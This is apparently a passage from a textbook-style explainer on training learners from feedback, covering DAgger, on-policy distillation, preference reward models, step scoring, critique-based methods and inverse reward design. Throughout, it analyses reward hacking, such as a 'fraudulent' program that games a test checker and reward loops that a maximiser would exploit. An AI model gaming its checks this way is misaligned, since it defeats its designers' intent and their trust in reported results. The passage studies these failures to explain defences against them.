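A teacher who can't name the right muscles can still tell a pupil which sound came out wrong, or say the word again slowly. Such feedback says more than a score but doesn't give the correct action. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) works out how much it helps a learner find a hidden sequence of N correct steps, with k possibilities for each step. In the earlier example of a six-digit code, N is 6 and k is 10.

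| What the learner finds out after each attempt | Attempts needed grow like | Rough figure for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is correct | k^N | 1,000,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | k × N | 60 |
| The correct version of the first wrong step | N | 6 |
| All the correct steps | a constant | 1 |

The feedback in the second row is still evaluative, because it shows where the learner's attempt went wrong without giving the correct step. The third row adds an instruction for one step, and the last contains only instruction.

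These figures hold only if the feedback is correct. If the lock pointed to the wrong digit, the learner would discard a correct one. Richer feedback reduces the learner's guesswork but gives the source of the feedback more chances to be wrong, so each form of feedback removes some specification errors and introduces others.

### Corrections on the learner's own attempts

Demonstrations give the learner no score to exploit, but as the steering example showed, the expert never visits the situations a learner's mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can, in the worst case, incur an extra loss of T²ε over T steps, if the loss per step is at most 1. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra loss would be 10,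 compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the labels collected so far.
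5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in a final check.

This is the earlier remedy of a teacher who sits in the car, and the feedback is still instructive.

Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the extra cost grows only like uTε. ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small on a road with a wide verge, but on a cliff road it can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

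DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and the learner had to reproduce it from the game's images. With plain imitation, more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and hardly showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with about 1,000 labelled images, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The learner also got stuck under DAgger, but it then received labels for those positions and learned to get free.

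With DAgger, the designer doesn't have to score behaviour nobody foresaw, but does need an expert who knows the right action wherever the learner ends up. For Mario, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and few real tasks have such an expert. The training loss is also a proxy. It may count every departure from the expert's action equally, although a departure at the edge of the track matters far more than one in the middle. This proxy is still safer than most rewards, because the learner does best on it by copying the expert.

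For language models, a stronger model can take the expert's place. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a reply, and a teacher model calculates the probability it would give each possible next token at every position in that reply. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares copying a teacher's own texts to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

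The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, added up over the reply. For a token that the student actually wrote, the training signal is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the signal is about +1.1, and the token becomes more likely. Used alone, this number is evaluative because it scores one action. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that it acts as an implicit reward for each token. The feedback becomes instructive if the student also receives the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens, because it can then learn what the teacher would have written instead.

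According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, on-policy distillation is now standard in industry. It needs no reward function for the task, and the student reaches the optimum when it matches the teacher. But the student can come to match the teacher more closely without becoming more accurate. *Correcting or Continuing* (2026) describes how this can happen when the student's reply already contains an error, because the teacher predicts how that text would continue. If the student has written that 7 × 8 is 54, the teacher may carry on with 54 in the next line. The paper finds that the method works when the student's replies are broadly correct, and can fail when training concentrates on the problems the student gets wrong.

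A better teacher doesn't always help. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student under four teachers, and the student improved least under the best-performing one. Improvement depended on whether the teacher's token-by-token signal distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. In runs examined by *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), the loss stopped falling while student and teacher still differed substantially.

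*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds that distillation raised every student's accuracy on a single attempt, but never to the level the student could already reach with many attempts. The share of problems a student could solve in many attempts changed by about 10 percentage points or less in most settings. The teacher's performance was also an upper limit, and smaller students stayed further below it. On this evidence, distillation mainly makes a student more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

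### Comparisons between attempts

People who cannot demonstrate a task or score the result can often still say which of two attempts is better. This preference is evaluative because it concerns only the attempts being compared, not the best possible one. It is also relative, so the preferred attempt may still be bad.

Most training methods turn preferences back into a single number, the reward model's prediction. A common reward model assigns each reply a score r, fitted on the assumption that people choose A over B with probability

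1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 73% of people choose A, the scores differ by about 1. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), places this method at the most compressed end of a spectrum that begins with full written critiques. The method can still work very well. The survey cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after training on preferences.

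Comparisons spare the designer from inventing numbers, which even trained people fail at, as the study of the hungry agent showed. But the reward model can still end up with wrong weights, because the fitted gap between two scores reflects how many people agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, while only 60% notice a factual error and prefer the accurate version. The fitted gaps are log(99/1), or 4.6, for spelling and log(60/40), or 0.4, for the fact. If the reward model adds the two effects, it will score a false reply with correct spelling far above an accurate reply with a spelling mistake, even if no annotator expressed that preference.

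Some sets of preferences cannot be represented by scores. If two-thirds of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting model gives all three replies the same score, so the learner does not receive the majority's preference on any pair.

In the four-reply example, preferences would help only if the annotators looked at something the checker missed. An annotator who read the code would choose the correct program A over the fraudulent D. One who only ran both programs would see the same output, notice that D was faster, and choose D. Optimising hard against the fitted scores then leads to the same over-optimisation seen in the experiments with a gold reward model.

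### Scores for steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. This makes credit assignment easier, because a pointless detour can receive a low score even when the final answer is right. The feedback is still evaluative and corresponds roughly to the second row of the table.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, note that developers typically train these models on scalar rewards, such as final outcomes or estimates of the value of intermediate states. A flaw in the final checker can therefore affect the step scores. For example, if fraudulent programs pass the tests, the steps that lead to them will get high scores.

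More scores also mean more errors. If a step checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct 30-step solution has only a 55% chance of passing every check.

The designer also has to combine the step scores, and each simple rule has a flaw. Adding them favours long solutions, since 30 acceptable steps earn more than 10. Averaging them lets a model offset a mistake with trivial steps. One wrong step in five gives an average of 0.8, but 15 more steps that state the obvious raise it to 0.95. Taking the lowest score prevents both problems, but a single correct step marked wrong then gives the whole solution a low score.

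Potential-based shaping suggests a better rule, which is to add each change in the estimated chance of success to the reward, then subtract the sum of those changes at the end. Padding and repeated steps then add nothing to the total reward, even if the estimate is bad.

### Learning from written critiques

A critique can evaluate, explain and instruct in one sentence: "This fails on an empty list, so check the length first." Turning that sentence into a change in a model's weights is hard. Two recent methods do this in different ways.

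The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues, from September 2025, treats a critique as a description of the reply that earned it. A model writes replies, a critic comments on them, and training teaches the model to produce each reply when it sees the question together with that comment. Bad replies are useful too, since the model learns them as examples of what earns bad comments. At test time, the user puts favourable feedback in front of the question, and the model writes the kind of reply that would earn it. In the ideal case, the probability of reply o to question x under feedback c is proportional to

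(original probability of o) × (probability that the critic writes c about o)

In the four-reply example, suppose the critic writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the replies that pass the tests and 5% of those that fail. Asking for a reply that would get this feedback raises the probability of A from 30% to 86%, and of D from 1% to 3%. Both probabilities rise by the same factor because the critic can't distinguish A from D.

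Luo and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the critic. Training on a fixed set of replies raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for a baseline trained only on correct replies. They then let the model generate new replies under favourable feedback, collected fresh critiques and trained it again. After this, critiques matched scores but did not clearly beat them. Average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using scores from the same critic. On three tests of general reasoning, accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based method.

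The policy learned what the comments meant. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 68.5% when the requested feedback was favourable and 17.1% when it called the reply incoherent. When the requested feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74% of replies contained code.

Luo and colleagues' method still depends indirectly on scalar rewards and verifiers, though they present it as a way to do without them. They selected training problems on which the model had given both right and wrong answers, which requires knowing the right answers, and they used the critic's numerical scores to pick out favourable comments. Their derivation also shows that asking for favourable feedback is equivalent to maximising a reward under a KL penalty of strength 1, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the critic writes that feedback. In the idealised case of one fixed phrase, n rounds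 of retraining correspond to a penalty of strength 1/n. If the critic praised D every time and A 90% of the time, D would overtake A after 33 rounds.

In the experiments, replies kept getting shorter and training became unstable when the favourable comments included praise for conciseness. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short replies earned approving comments, and training on those comments made replies even shorter. Removing comments about length solved the problem.

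In a method from January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues use a critique to find the faulty part of a model's attempt. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. With the feedback added to its prompt, the same model then recalculates the probability of every token in its attempt. Training moves the original predictions towards the informed ones, so the model serves as its own teacher in on-policy distillation. In one example, a model had to list the numbers up to n and wrote code that included n itself. With "Don't include n" in the prompt, its probabilities fell mainly at the part of the code that set the end of the range, whereas GRPO would have lowered the probability of the whole program.

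The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a standard coding benchmark. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and the method reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. They trained with half of each problem's tests and measured accuracy on all the tests, so these figures show progress on the training problems and don't measure performance on new ones.

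The gain has two sources. The method beat GRPO even when the researchers averaged the token signals into one number per attempt, which shows that the content of the feedback helped. Separate signals for each token helped further. The most useful feedback combined error messages with a successful attempt by the model itself. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with only a successful attempt to compare against, and 48.3% with both.

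This reliance on successful attempts means that a faulty checker can again mislead the model. The prompt presents an attempt that passed the tests as a "correct solution". In the four-reply example, that attempt could be a fraudulent program, and the model would then revise its honest attempts to be more like it.

Text feedback has a clear advantage when successes are very rare, because a pass-or-fail reward gives no direction until the first pass. On nine problems that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts, training on error messages found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated sampling and 36% for continuing a conversation that included the feedback. The comparison covers only problems that at least one of the methods eventually solved.

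Another approach is to have the model try again after reading a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model's first attempts to resemble its better second attempts, so that it no longer needs the critique. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, apply a similar idea to tasks with no answer key, such as playing a character or a customer. Their model averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 before training, although GRPO did slightly better on two of the tasks. In simulated social encounters, GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets as training went on, while the model trained with critiques kept more of this ability. A critique can mention a leaked secret that a single score might hide when the rest of the conversation went well.

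### When language feedback is no harder than reward

Xu and colleagues prove a general result behind the example of the code. Their learner never sees a reward, only feedback in words. It considers a set of hypotheses, one of them true, each describing the task fully enough to fix the reward of every action. The result needs four conditions:

1. The learner can work out from any hypothesis what each action would earn.
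2. It can measure how badly a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis, as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1.
3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.
4. The feedback is discriminative. If a hypothesis η is wrong about the reward of an action a, feedback on that action counts against it:

(r*(a) − r_η(a))² ≤ C × (average loss of η − average loss of the true hypothesis)

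where r* is the true reward, r_η is the reward according to η, and C is a constant.

They measure difficulty by the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise a learner that had seen the feedback on all the earlier ones. Under these conditions, this sequence is never longer with language feedback than with rewards. The fourth condition requires any hypothesis that fits the feedback to be nearly right about the rewards, so the feedback rules out at least as much as the rewards would have, and it can rule out far more, as the table shows.

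"No harder" refers to this measure of difficulty. Xu and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds. This guarantees slower learning than the √T typical for rewards, unless the loss has extra structure, such as being a squared error.

The third condition rules out the specification error by assumption. If a critic reliably praises fraudulent programs, a false hypothesis will fit its feedback best. The algorithm permanently discards hypotheses that fit noticeably worse than the best one, so it would discard the true hypothesis and learn the wrong task.

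Real critics can be biased in this way. Tayal and colleagues report that models, especially small ones, get worse at correcting themselves when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. Error messages and test results avoid this problem, but a model can read an accurate message and still blame the wrong line. Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback may prevent their method from learning. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

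A mistaken critique can do damage that a mistaken score can't, because it can introduce an error the learner would hardly ever have made. Under a policy gradient, a score that is too high strengthens something the learner already did. A critique, right or wrong, lets the learner make a change without having to find it through exploration. For example, if a critic wrongly objects that a loop skips the last item, a model that acts on the objection will add code that processes the item a second time.

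### Praise and blame as messages

People have long trained animals and children with rewards, so it is natural to let them train machines the same way. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people choose rewards that would successfully teach a reward-maximising learner.

Participants in the study trained cartoon dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, going up twice and then right twice to avoid a garden on the four tiles at the bottom right. Participants saw single moves by different dogs and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

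Of 39 participants, 36 gave responses that would reward a dog for going round in circles, by their own judgement of what a dog would like. One such loop goes up, up and right along the path, then down through the garden and back to the start. The dog collects rewards on the path, takes two punishments in the garden, and usually earns another reward for leaving it. Each loop was worth an average of +1.20. Walking straight to the house earns at most 4 points, one for each move, and then the episode ends. Four loops would earn 4.8 points, so a dog that maximised its rewards would keep looping instead of going home.

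This is the same fault as the progress bonus that keeps a robot pacing back and forth, except that here ordinary people produced it without writing a reward function. To check whether this happened only because words like "good dog" are messages by nature, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half only verbal ones. The two groups created loops about equally often, in 36 and 35 cases out of 40. Ho and colleagues found the same strong tendency to use rewards as signals in further experiments, where the dogs improved over time or actually learned from the feedback.

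They contrast the reward maximiser with a learner that treats each response as evidence about what the teacher wants. Suppose this learner expects the teacher to praise 90% of right moves and 10% of wrong ones. One "good dog" for moving up multiplies the odds that up is right by 9, and a second does so again. Once the learner is sure, it gains nothing by going back for more praise, so it has no reason to repeat the loop. For this learner, praise works almost as an instruction to do the same thing again in that situation.

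A learner that interprets feedback can be wrong about what the teacher means by it. Only 15 of the 39 participants in the first experiment clearly praised right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that took this praise to mean "right move" would conclude that going backwards was correct.

### A written reward as evidence

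Designers' reward functions can be read in the same spirit. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as a clue to the true one, to be understood in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

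Here β measures the designer's competence and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 0, the written reward carries no information about the true reward. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

In the earlier example, a designer wrote a reward for grass and dirt and never thought of lava. Suppose the robot considers three possibilities for the true value of crossing lava: −10, 0 and +10. The training environment contained no lava, so all three would have led to the same behaviour there, and the written reward is no evidence for one over another. The robot therefore treats the value of lava as uncertain.

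Knowing this isn't enough, because the three values average 0 and a robot that maximised its expected reward would still take a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best outcome under the worst plausible reward, which takes it around the lava. In their simulations, these robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The advantage persisted when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, but the task became much harder when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains.

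The method can also guard against gaming a measurement. In another test, two sensors agreed about every tile during training, but one later registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The four-reply example is similar. If the designer had tried the checker only on honest programs, "passes the tests quickly" and "solves the problem" would have fit those programs equally well, and the learner would have to treat both readings as possible. D earns 1.05 on the first reading and 0 on the second, while A earns 1 on both, so a cautious learner would choose A.

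All this depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know which environment the designer had in mind and how the designer expected it to behave there. The true reward, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities the learner considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, adds that the learner needs a starting probability for each possibility and a practical way to update it. The original experiments used rewards that were weighted sums of features and modelled the designer's mistakes as random. Most participants in the grid-world study of trial-and-error design made the same kind of mistake, which gives reason to doubt that designers' mistakes are random. A proxy that already fails in the training environment will also mislead a learner that treats it as evidence of good behaviour there.

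Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything its designer never considered will avoid a pot of gold as well as a pool of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the learner will have to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. One answer could tell the robot how to treat lava, which it can't learn from any amount of training on grass and dirt.
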